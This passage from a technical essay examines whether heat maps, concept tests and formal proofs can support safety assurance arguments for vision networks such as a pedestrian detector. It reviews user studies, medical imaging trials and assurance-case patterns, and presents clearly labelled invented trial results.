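Without a warning or an explanation, people gave the faulty network a 4, so they would probably have recommended it. Each kind of explanation lowered the rating to 3, a statistically significant drop. This is an improvement, but 3 is the middle of the scale, and an undecided assessor has not found the fault. The influential training images also lowered the rating of the sound network to 3, so they may have made people more cautious in general without helping them to tell the networks apart.

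With SmoothGrad maps, the median ratings were the same with or without a warning, although a warning should have made the task easier. The sound network got a 4 and the faulty one a 3. Among people who had been warned, the 3 did not differ significantly from the rating without an explanation. Only TCAV led them to reject the faulty network, and only when the cue was visible. TCAV tests a suspicion directly, whereas someone with a heat map has to judge whether the highlighted area means anything.

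Among people who had been warned but saw no explanation, the faulty network got a higher rating than the sound one. This odd result is a reason not to read too much into differences of a single step.

Part of the failure comes from the maps. Adebayo and colleagues compared them by structural similarity, where 1 means identical. For the bone-age network with planted hospital tags, they defined an ideal map that highlights only the tag. On X-rays with a tag, the faulty network's maps had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 to this ideal. The sound network's maps scored 0.46 to 0.61, although that network did not rely on the tag. An assessor who sees a highlighted tag therefore cannot be sure that it influenced the decision.

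The researchers compared the faulty network's maps with those of the sound one on X-rays without a tag. The similarity was 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the methods and 0.75 for guided backpropagation. The researchers conclude that such maps do not reveal an unknown cue. By their own rule of thumb, however, values below 0.4 mean only weak similarity, so the fault had considerably changed the maps from those three methods. But an assessor has no sound version of the network for comparison and could not tell from a changed map that a hospital tag was the reason.

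For the pedestrian detector, the choice of crops therefore matters as much as the choice of method. The maps cannot highlight a zebra crossing if none of the crops shows one, but if some do, the maps may highlight the crossing even when the detector does not depend on it.

The experiment was easier than certification in that dog breeds carry no risk, but most assessors would know more about testing than these participants did. An assessor could also ask the applicant to paint out the crossing and run the detector again, while the participants could only look. But people ask for such a test only if something has made them suspicious, and the experiment measured how well explanations raise suspicion.

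Researchers have used heat maps to find cues they had not been warned about, such as the tag on the horse photographs. An assessor cannot use these successes to estimate how often people miss a cue, because cues that nobody finds go unreported. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) gives a more favourable view of the methods. It proposes a score for comparing how well different kinds of explanation detect unknown spurious cues, and according to its subtitle some "may be effective". But even if an explanation contains a sign of the fault, a person still has to notice it.

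Showing people the whole model does not guarantee this either. Adebayo and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues with models that predicted house prices from a simple weighted sum. People who could read every weight still found it hard to spot the models' mistakes.

People may have done better with the husky network because they saw as many wrong answers as right ones, and because the misleading cue was in the background, away from the animal. An applicant who shows assessors mainly successful detections leaves out most of the errors, which are the most useful part of that evidence. Assessors would have a better chance of noticing a misleading cue if the applicant included all the missed pedestrians from the test set, or a random sample if there are too many.

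### What doctors gained

Doctors are more like assessors than online workers are, in that they are used to making serious decisions from images. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of studies with clinicians, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own and 87.7% once they saw the network's prediction. Adding SmoothGrad maps raised this to 88.5%, but the further improvement was not significant.

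Without the middle condition, the experiment would have seemed to show that a network with heat maps improves accuracy by six percentage points. An applicant needs the same comparison, because if assessors do better with a full file of evidence than with none, the improvement may come from the error rates in the file rather than the pictures.

The review rates only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. One of the eight surveyed 97 clinicians, who found Grad-CAM easy to understand and trustworthy. A survey can show that clinicians like the maps, but not that the maps improve their decisions.

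Another study, *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, reports a much larger benefit. Three radiologists looked at 912 images, first without Grad-CAM maps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and their reading time fell by about a quarter. But they had already seen the images when they got the maps, which may explain both gains. Half of the images should have appeared with maps first, or different radiologists should have read them with and without maps.

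*Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification* (2023) includes random maps as a useful control. Three radiologists with different levels of experience judged 160 chest X-rays for a collapsed lung, first with the network's prediction and then with a map as well. Grad-CAM or an attention-based method produced 140 of the maps, ten were artificial maps made from expert outlines of the affected area, and ten were random. If readers rate random maps as highly as real ones, their ratings are little evidence of the method's quality.

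Some studies compare maps with where experts look or what they outline. Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods*, recorded where five radiologists looked on chest X-rays. By one measure, Grad-CAM maps matched the radiologists' gaze about as well as the radiologists matched one another. *MedicalPatchNet*, which presents a network for chest X-rays, compares how often the brightest point of each method's map lies inside an area that experts had outlined. Such agreement makes a map look sensible to a doctor, but it does not measure whether the doctor learns anything from it. Kim and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues both found that scores for how well maps locate the object were poor predictors of people's performance.

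### Predicting what activates a unit

For a traceability document, the assessor has to understand units rather than decisions. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether pictures of a unit help people predict its activation. Participants saw up to nine images that activate the unit strongly and up to nine that activate it weakly. These reference images were photographs or synthetic images from feature visualisation. They then had to choose which of two new photographs activated the unit more.

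People chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with photographs. Without reference images, they did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with synthetic images. With only one reference image, accuracy fell to 65% for synthetic images and 73% for photographs. Nine photographs are therefore better evidence than one, and an applicant can collect them without synthesising anything.

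The first experiment had only 10 participants. A second, with 23, found no significant difference between lay people and people who knew about such networks. This suggests that an assessor needs no special training to use the pictures, although a moderate difference could easily go undetected in a group this small.

In a task with two options, accuracy overstates understanding because some correct answers are lucky guesses. If people know the answer in a share *k* of cases and guess in the rest, their accuracy is

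accuracy = *k* + (1 − *k*)/2

An accuracy of 92% then means that they knew the answer in 84% of cases, and an accuracy of 82% means that they knew it in 64%.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) used the same task to test whether newer and larger networks are easier to understand. More than 1,900 online participants gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine networks. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some had learned from about a million images and others from 400 million.

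For every network, accuracy was about 80% with photographs as references, and photographs helped more than synthetic images. Neither larger networks nor more training data made units easier to understand, and the newest designs did slightly worse than GoogLeNet. An applicant who replaces the pedestrian detector with a larger model should therefore not expect the traceability document to become easier to read.

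The most important result for traceability came from making the task slightly harder. At first, the two new photographs were among those that activated the unit most and least in the whole dataset. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues also tried less extreme photographs, starting at the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, and kept the same reference images. Accuracy dropped sharply when the reference images were photographs and fell almost to the level of guessing when they were synthetic. Units that people had understood well in the easier task were not always easy to understand in the harder one.

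This supports the earlier doubt about labels based on a unit's nine strongest activations, because people learned much less from the pictures about the unit's more ordinary responses.

The task is close to checking one entry in a traceability document, and an applicant can adapt it to test the written label too. One group would see the nine photographs and another only the word "legs". Both groups should then predict the unit's activations on new photographs, drawn from the middle of the unit's range as well as the extremes. If the second group predicts poorly, the label is inadequate, even if it seems to fit the pictures.

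Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. At the same rate, the pedestrian detector's 1,376 convolutional units would need about 41,000 responses and cost around $5,000. This is affordable, but it would test only individual units, not how they work together.

### A trial for the pedestrian detector

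An applicant can choose a task in which pictures are likely to look useful. Pictures helped people most when a network relied on something away from the main object or when the task was to recognise a unit's most extreme activations. They helped little or not at all when the classes looked alike, and people who saw them did not reliably reject a network with a fault they had not suspected. The trial's task should therefore be the decision the assessor will actually make, which for the pedestrian detector is whether to accept it for its stated use.

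To score such decisions, the applicant needs detectors whose faults are known. Engineers can train several sound versions and several with planted faults, as Adebayo and colleagues did. The faults should differ in how visible they are: reliance on zebra crossings, on dark coats, and on slight blur across the whole image. The engineers confirm each fault by calculating its spurious score. The people who prepare the heat maps should not know which versions are faulty, or they may select maps that reveal the fault.

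The participants should be safety engineers who have not worked on the detector, ideally including some of the assessor's staff. Each participant judges some detectors from the performance evidence alone and others from the same evidence with heat maps. The applicant randomizes which detectors come with maps and the order in which they appear. Nobody sees the same detector twice. If there are enough participants, some should get three similar training images instead of maps, and others should get an edge detector's maps as a control.

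Participants accept each detector, refuse it or ask for a particular test, and they name the cue they suspect. The applicant should report refusals for the wrong reason separately, because they do not show that the maps revealed the fault. A request to test the detector on crops without zebra crossings should count as a success, because an assessor would find the fault that way.

Suppose 12 engineers each judge eight detectors, four with maps and four without, and two of each four are faulty. Each condition then has 24 judgements of faulty detectors and 24 of sound ones. The results below are invented. "Stopped" means that the engineer refused the detector or asked for a test.

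| | Performance evidence only | With heat maps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faulty detectors stopped | 6 of 24 (25%) | 15 of 24 (62.5%) |
| Sound detectors stopped | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 9 of 24 (37.5%) |
| Difference | 12.5 points | 25 points |

The first row alone overstates the benefit of the maps, because the engineers also stopped three times as many sound detectors. Much of the increase therefore reflects greater suspicion of every detector. The difference between the two rows is a better measure, and it rose by only 12.5 points. With 24 judgements, the 62.5% figure has a margin of error of about 19 points either way, and the true margin is wider because several judgements come from the same person. A trial of this size could not confirm a small benefit, though it could reveal a very large one.

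The engineers can also do a shorter version of the prediction task. After studying the maps, they predict the detector's answer to each of 40 new crops, shown without maps. The detector gets half of these crops wrong. This would show whether the engineers had learned a rule they could apply, even if their approval decisions did not change.

Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Colin and colleagues estimate that evaluating one method on one task costs about $50, and one of Kim and colleagues' Grad-CAM studies cost $70 for 50 people. Engineers' time costs far more, so it makes sense to test the instructions and images on online workers first. Each planted fault can be used only once per person. An engineer who has heard that a detector relied on zebra crossings will look for crossings in the next trial, so the applicant will need a new fault.

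## Using the results in a safety argument

After making the heat maps, testing them and trying them out on engineers, the applicant must still state in the assurance case what they show about safety. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides such a case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a particular object, such as "the detector finds at least 95% of pedestrians in daylight". Evidence, such as a test report, establishes facts. The argument is the rule that connects the evidence to the claim, in this example that the test photographs resemble the roads on which the car will drive.

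Safety engineers use the word "defeater" for a doubt that would break an argument, and the assessor looks for these. Some defeaters contradict the claim, for example if the detector finds only 90% of pedestrians in a second test. Others leave the claim open but remove its support, for example if the test photographs came from the same streets as the training photographs. Defeaters of heat map evidence are usually of the second kind. The detector may well rely on the people in a photograph, but a map that partly copies the photograph is no evidence that it does.

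Lee and colleagues sort evidence into seven families, including empirical, mechanistic and formal. A region score calculated from 500 crops is a measurement on a sample, so the assessor should ask the same questions about it as about any other test result. This applies even if the applicant presents heat maps as mechanistic evidence because they seem to show how the network works.

### Where explanations enter

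*Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation* (Schwalbe and Schels, 2020) proposes a template for arguing that a neural network is unlikely to contain systematic faults. The argument has three branches: the network performs safely on a representative test set, it withstands relevant disturbances of the input, and it uses the correct concepts and relations. Explanations belong in the third branch, which Schwalbe and Schels include because the range of possible images is too complex for the other two to cover. A related paper, *Structuring the Safety Argumentation for Deep Neural Network Based Perception* (2020), lists incorrect internal logic among the weaknesses of neural networks that existing standards do not sufficiently consider.

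The template uses feature visualisation and attribution as evidence that the network represents the essential concepts. Schwalbe and Schels call both methods qualitative and want to add measurements. They tried this on a traffic-sign classifier with an accuracy of 98.2%, training a small linear model to find the digit 3 in its activations. The best overlap (IoU) with the labelled digits, averaged over ten runs, was 0.47. When they trained the linear model with the same error measure but without a preparatory stage, the overlap was 0.09. A low score can therefore come from a badly trained linear model, so an assessor should not take it as proof that the network lacks the concept.

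Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, provide a pattern for arguing that the explanations themselves are adequate. Its top claim is that a given model is sufficiently interpretable in a given context, and three narrower claims support it:

- **Right method:** the explanation is of the type the reader needs and is faithful enough to the model.
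- **Right context:** the right people get it at the right time and in the right setting.
- **Right format:** those people can understand it.

For the pedestrian detector, randomisation and deletion tests would support the claim about the method, and a trial with safety engineers would support the one about the format. Ward and Habli insist on both kinds of evidence because an explanation can satisfy its readers without being accurate. They also warn that even highly faithful explanations can mislead, for instance when several quite different explanations fit the model equally well.

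An applicant could prove every claim in this pattern for a detector that misses half of all pedestrians. The pattern supports a claim of interpretability, and a separate argument has to connect interpretability with safety. Ward and Habli leave a more concrete link between the two to future work.

Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, offer a way to make the connection. They mark six points in an assurance case at which a separate argument has to justify confidence. One of these concerns whether the performance results really support the performance claim. In simplified form, the applicant has to justify this step:

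result on the sample > target ⇒ probability that the safety requirement holds > required probability

An applicant might argue that a detector which finds 98% of partly hidden people in a test will find at least 95% of them on the road. To use region scores the same way, the applicant would have to show that detectors with higher scores miss fewer people in new surroundings, perhaps by comparing many trained versions. Without such a relationship, the scores cannot replace a miss rate, but they can still help show whether the miss rate from the test will hold elsewhere.

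Burton and colleagues used pictures of units in a safety argument for a network trained to detect pedestrians. They traced activations back to the image and found channels that responded to the lower half of the body. Then they masked the lower half of every detected pedestrian in 383 photographs. Ten selected channels had been active there in 80% to 85% of cases, but with the mask they were active in only 5% to 25%. They conclude that counting missed people would not have revealed this sensitivity, and they question whether the test set is adequate for finding faults involving hidden body parts.

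This is a useful way to bring a unit's function into a safety argument, because it leads to a better test set. However, the paper reports no control in which the mask covered an equal area of background, and the experiment measured activations rather than missed pedestrians.

### An argument for the pedestrian detector

Others have also built safety arguments around pedestrian detection. The German project KI-Absicherung used it as its example, according to Schwalbe's *Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD* (2023). Feifel (2025) wrote a doctoral thesis on it.

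Suppose the applicant wants to claim that "detections rest on the person, not the surroundings". This claim is too broad, so the applicant limits it to daylight crops with a pedestrian 10 to 40 metres away. Engineers then collect the following evidence (the results are invented for this example).

| Evidence | Result | What would defeat it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Region scores from integrated gradients | The person outweighs the background in 465 of 500 crops with a black baseline and 455 with a grey one | The outlines include some of the road, or another reasonable baseline reverses the result |
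| Randomisation test of these maps | Correlation of 0.2 with maps from a randomised network, against 0.8 between two trained versions | The maps depend on the weights but still put the influence in the wrong place |
| Background replaced, person kept | The detector still finds 588 of 600 people | The new backgrounds resemble the old ones, or the detector responds to the cut edge around the person |
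| Person removed, background kept | The detector still reports a pedestrian in 9 of 600 crops | The filled-in area looks so unnatural that the detector rejects the crop for that reason |

The randomisation test supports the claim only indirectly, by removing one doubt about the region scores. If the maps failed it, the applicant would have to drop those scores. The two tests with edited photographs would still be valid, because they measure the detector's output without using a heat map, and they deserve more weight for the same reason. If the detector stopped detecting a third of the people on new backgrounds, the claim would be false even if the region scores looked good.

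Engineers can check some of the defeaters. To find out whether cut edges affect detection, they can cut each person out of a photograph and paste them back into it. If the detector then finds someone it had missed, the cut edge may be helping. They can also paste a cut-out lamp post into a photograph of an empty road and see whether the detector reports a pedestrian.

The applicant needs to examine each of the 12 cases in which the detector lost a person. They make up 2% of the 600 crops, and if the crops are a random sample, the true share is below about 3.2% with 95% confidence. But if ten of the 12 people were standing in front of snow, the average would hide a fault, and the applicant would have to exclude snow from the claim or retrain the detector.

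Reliance on dark coats is a defeater for all four lines of evidence. A detector that relies on them would still produce good results, because the coat counts as part of the person, stays in place when the background changes and disappears when engineers remove the person. The four lines of evidence are therefore less independent than they seem, and the applicant also needs to test the detector with recoloured clothing.

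With the coat question still open, the evidence permits wording like this:

> The person received more attribution than the background in at least 91% of 500 randomly chosen daylight crops, whichever of two baselines was used. Each crop contained a detected pedestrian 10 to 40 metres away. Model version 3.2 still found 98% of 600 people after engineers replaced the background, and it reported a pedestrian in 1.5% of 600 crops after they removed the person.

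The results do not justify claiming that the detector ignores the surroundings or that it recognises people by their shape. The detector may use the pavement when there is one, and none of the tests examined shape.

The claim also covers only people whom the detector found in the original photographs, while the hazard comes from those it misses. The claim therefore belongs beside the miss rate in the assurance case. If the detector misses 4% of people in the test, the assessor may suspect that it will miss more in streets with other backgrounds. This evidence makes that less likely, but it cannot make a 4% miss rate acceptable.

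### An illustration from weld inspection

*Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) shows heat maps alongside a full calculation of risk. ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable", a principle in British regulation that requires people to reduce a risk until further reduction would be out of proportion to the benefit. The team includes staff of the Health and Safety Executive, but the paper's example, a convolutional network for finding defects in X-ray images of welds, is an illustration and not an approval.

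The network classified 231 of 246 test images correctly. It misclassified nine defective welds as sound, two cracked and seven porous. Di Francesco and colleagues combined these counts with estimated costs to compare three ways of working. In the hybrid version, an inspector checks the image whenever the network predicts a crack or a lack of penetration (missing weld metal at the joint).

| Expected cost per image | Inspector only | Network only | Hybrid |
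| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sound weld | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Cracked weld | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |

The hybrid is the cheapest option for sound welds but expensive for cracked ones, because the inspector never sees a crack that the network has missed. If the three types of defect are equally common, the hybrid is worth using only when more than about 84.5% of welds are sound. These results assume that inspectors make no mistakes, which Di Francesco and colleagues call unrealistic.

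The paper also shows a gradient map and a Grad-CAM map for one weld with a lack of penetration. Both highlight the dark line where metal is missing, and the paper counts this as evidence of a valid decision process. This evidence is weak because the network classified this image correctly and recognised all 60 test images with this defect. Maps of the nine missed defects would have been more informative. None of the costs in the table depends on a heat map, so the decision would have been the same without them.

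### Proofs about a motion predictor

Formal proofs avoid the limits of sampling. In their 2017 case study of a highway motion predictor, Cheng and colleagues tried to prove that the predictor would never suggest a large leftward velocity when there was a vehicle on the left.

They translated each network into mixed-integer linear constraints, which are linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. In a common version of this translation, a ReLU with input *z* between −*M* and *M* and output *y* gets a switch *b* that is either 0 or 1:

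*y* ≥ 0,  *y* ≥ *z*,  *y* ≤ *M b*,  *y* ≤ *z* + *M*(1 − *b*)

The inequalities force *y* to equal *z* if *b* is 1 and to be zero if *b* is 0. A solver then searches all inputs with a vehicle on the left for the one with the highest sideways velocity. The network labels in the table presumably mean four layers of 10 to 60 neurons each.

| Network | Highest sideways velocity with a vehicle on the left | Time |
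| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 × 10 | 0.69 | 5.4 s |
| 4 × 20 | 0.47 | 549.1 s |
| 4 × 25 | 2.11 | 28.2 s |
| 4 × 40 | 1.96 | 645.9 s |
| 4 × 50 | 1.73 | 13,351.2 s |
| 4 × 60 | Not found before the time limit | – |
| 4 × 60 | Proved never to exceed 3 m/s | 11,059.8 s |

The networks were trained on the same data, but the highest velocity varied between them by a factor of more than four. With a limit of 1 m/s, only the two smallest networks would pass. The paper does not state the limit it used, and it gives the unit only in the last row. Checking the training data therefore cannot replace checking each trained network. For the largest network, the solver could not find the maximum, but it proved in about three hours that the maximum was no more than 3 m/s. An applicant who needs only a safe limit can sometimes prove one even when the solver cannot find the exact value.

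The proofs concern only the average of the predicted distribution, so the predictor could still give some probability to higher velocities. But they are much stronger than anything in the worked argument, because they hold for every input in the stated range.

The pedestrian detector is unlikely to get a similar proof. It evaluates about 650,000 ReLUs per crop, compared with perhaps 240 neurons in the largest predictor. A faster solver would not be enough, because nobody can write down the pixel values that make up a pedestrian. For the predictor, "there is a vehicle on the left" is a condition on a few of its 84 input numbers.

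### Explanations with proofs

Some explanations come with a proof. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) contrasts attribution methods with methods that find a set of features sufficient to guarantee the decision. VeriX is a tool that finds such sets for image networks.

Suppose a detector calculates the score 3*a* + *b* + *c* from three regions with values between 0 and 1, and reports a pedestrian if the score is above 2. In one crop, all three values are 1. If *a* keeps its value, the score is at least 3 whatever the values of *b* and *c*, so *a* alone guarantees the decision. If only *b* and *c* keep their values, the score can fall to 2, which is too low to report a pedestrian, so they don't guarantee it. The explanation is therefore *a*, and anyone can check the proof by repeating the arithmetic.

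This answers the doubt about faithfulness, because the guarantee is a fact about the network. But these tools usually allow only slight changes to the other pixels. A proof that the detector gives the same answer when the road becomes 5% brighter does not cover a different road. The guarantee also applies to only one crop at a time. If the required region contains a zebra crossing, the proof confirms that the detector has a fault. Kwiatkowska and Zhang say that certifying neural networks takes a lot of computation, and they recommend it for safety-critical or security-critical uses.

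In *Case Study*, Kadron, Gopinath and colleagues looked for rules that apply to many images. Their collaboration, which included NASA's Ames centre and Boeing, studied networks that use a camera image to estimate how far an aircraft is from the centre line of a runway or taxiway. A tool called Prophecy recorded which neurons were on or off for each image and used decision trees to connect these patterns with correct or incorrect outputs.

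One rule for a 24-layer industrial network is that the estimated distance is within 1 metre of the true distance if five particular neurons are off. It held for 1,792 of the 13,885 images in the dataset. To see what the neurons responded to, the team made maps for them with Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM. The example they show highlighted the area between the aircraft's nose and the centre line, as experts expected. A map for the network's output highlighted most of the image. In a scenario with incorrect outputs, the map highlighted a blue line that had probably confused the network.

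These rules come closer to neuron-to-feature traceability than a label for a single unit, because they connect a group of neurons to a requirement. But the solver could not handle the industrial network, so Kadron and colleagues had to check the rules on 2,777 further images. The rules for correct behaviour were very precise, and those for incorrect behaviour were right more than 70% of the time.

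They obtained proofs only for a much smaller network, with 128 brightness values as input and 32 neurons between input and output. For each sequence of similar images, they took the lowest and highest value of every pixel and considered all images within those limits that also fitted the rule. For 33 of 111 sequences, they proved that the estimated distance would not exceed 10 metres. When they chose sequences at random instead of by rule, they could not prove anything, so the rules helped find regions in which the network behaves consistently.

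Even these 33 proofs are weak evidence of accuracy. A network that always gave a distance of zero would pass, wherever the aircraft was. Kadron and colleagues could not prove that the estimates were correct, because nobody knows the true position for every possible image within the limits.

### Does approval need an explanation?

In *Explainability First!*, Borg (2019) argues that external safety assessors need explanations before anything else. He asks where the trace from a requirement should go when it reaches a neural network. It could continue to the code, the architecture, the weights or even single training examples. In *Explainable AI*, Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026) call for a move from "trust by performance" to "trust by understanding". They compare explanation to inspecting a structure and point out that explanations could help establish liability after a failure.

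Needing an explanation does not make the available ones good enough. Vinuesa and colleagues themselves warn that saliency maps can create a false sense of understanding, and they want to check explanations against physical laws. That is possible for a model of airflow, because airflow must conserve mass, but no physical law defines what a pedestrian looks like. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2021) reaches a more moderate conclusion, that explanation methods are valuable in a safety case but not sufficient on their own.

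Ghassemi and colleagues took a more sceptical position in 2021: explanations are useful for debugging but are no ground for trust. Much of the evidence fits this view, since heat maps led engineers to the source tag on the horse photographs, while people who saw heat maps of faulty networks often remained undecided. But debugging can also provide grounds for trust if the applicant knows how often it finds faults. In the invented trial with safety engineers, those with heat maps stopped 62.5% of the faulty detectors and 37.5% of the sound ones. Suppose an assessor initially sees a 20% chance that a new detector has such a fault. If an engineer with heat maps then accepts it, the chance falls to

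0.2 × 0.375 / (0.2 × 0.375 + 0.8 × 0.625) = 13%

The performance evidence alone would have reduced it to 18%. The maps therefore justify a little more trust, but only because tests with planted faults had measured how well the engineers could find them.

Rudin (2019) argues that people should stop explaining black-box models for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. This would remove the doubt about faithfulness, because the explanation would be the model. Ward and Habli describe a partial version already in medicine, a DeepMind system in which one network turns an eye scan into a map of the tissue and another uses the map to suggest a diagnosis. Doctors can check the map, which is also part of their normal procedure, although neither network is interpretable. A pedestrian detector could similarly mark heads, torsos and legs before it classifies the image.

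For images, though, models designed to be interpretable may still be hard to judge. In the study by Kim and colleagues, people accepted more than half of the wrong predictions from a network whose predictions were explained with stored image patches. A simpler model may also perform worse. Kadron and colleagues could not train a simpler network to be accurate enough on the industrial data. They still recommend starting with small networks that engineers can verify and adding complexity only as needed. An assessor could reasonably ask the applicant for a record of its attempt to use a small network.

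Others hold that performance evidence is enough. If a detector finds people reliably in a large and varied test, how it does so may not matter. The worked argument supports this position, because its best evidence came from a performance test in which the detector was run on edited photographs. Heat maps, like performance tests, are also limited by sampling.

It is hard to know whether the test was varied enough. To show with 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than one person in 100,000, the applicant would need about 300,000 independent crops without a miss, and the result would hold only for conditions like those in the crops. Burton and colleagues point out that a test set is likely to share the biases of the training data. *On Safety Assurance Case for Deep Learning Based Image Classification* adds that overall accuracy is not enough and that developers must also examine the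 causes of errors, such as classes that look alike. An applicant who relies on performance alone still has to decide which backgrounds, coats and weather to include in the test, and heat maps of the detector's failures can suggest others nobody had thought of.
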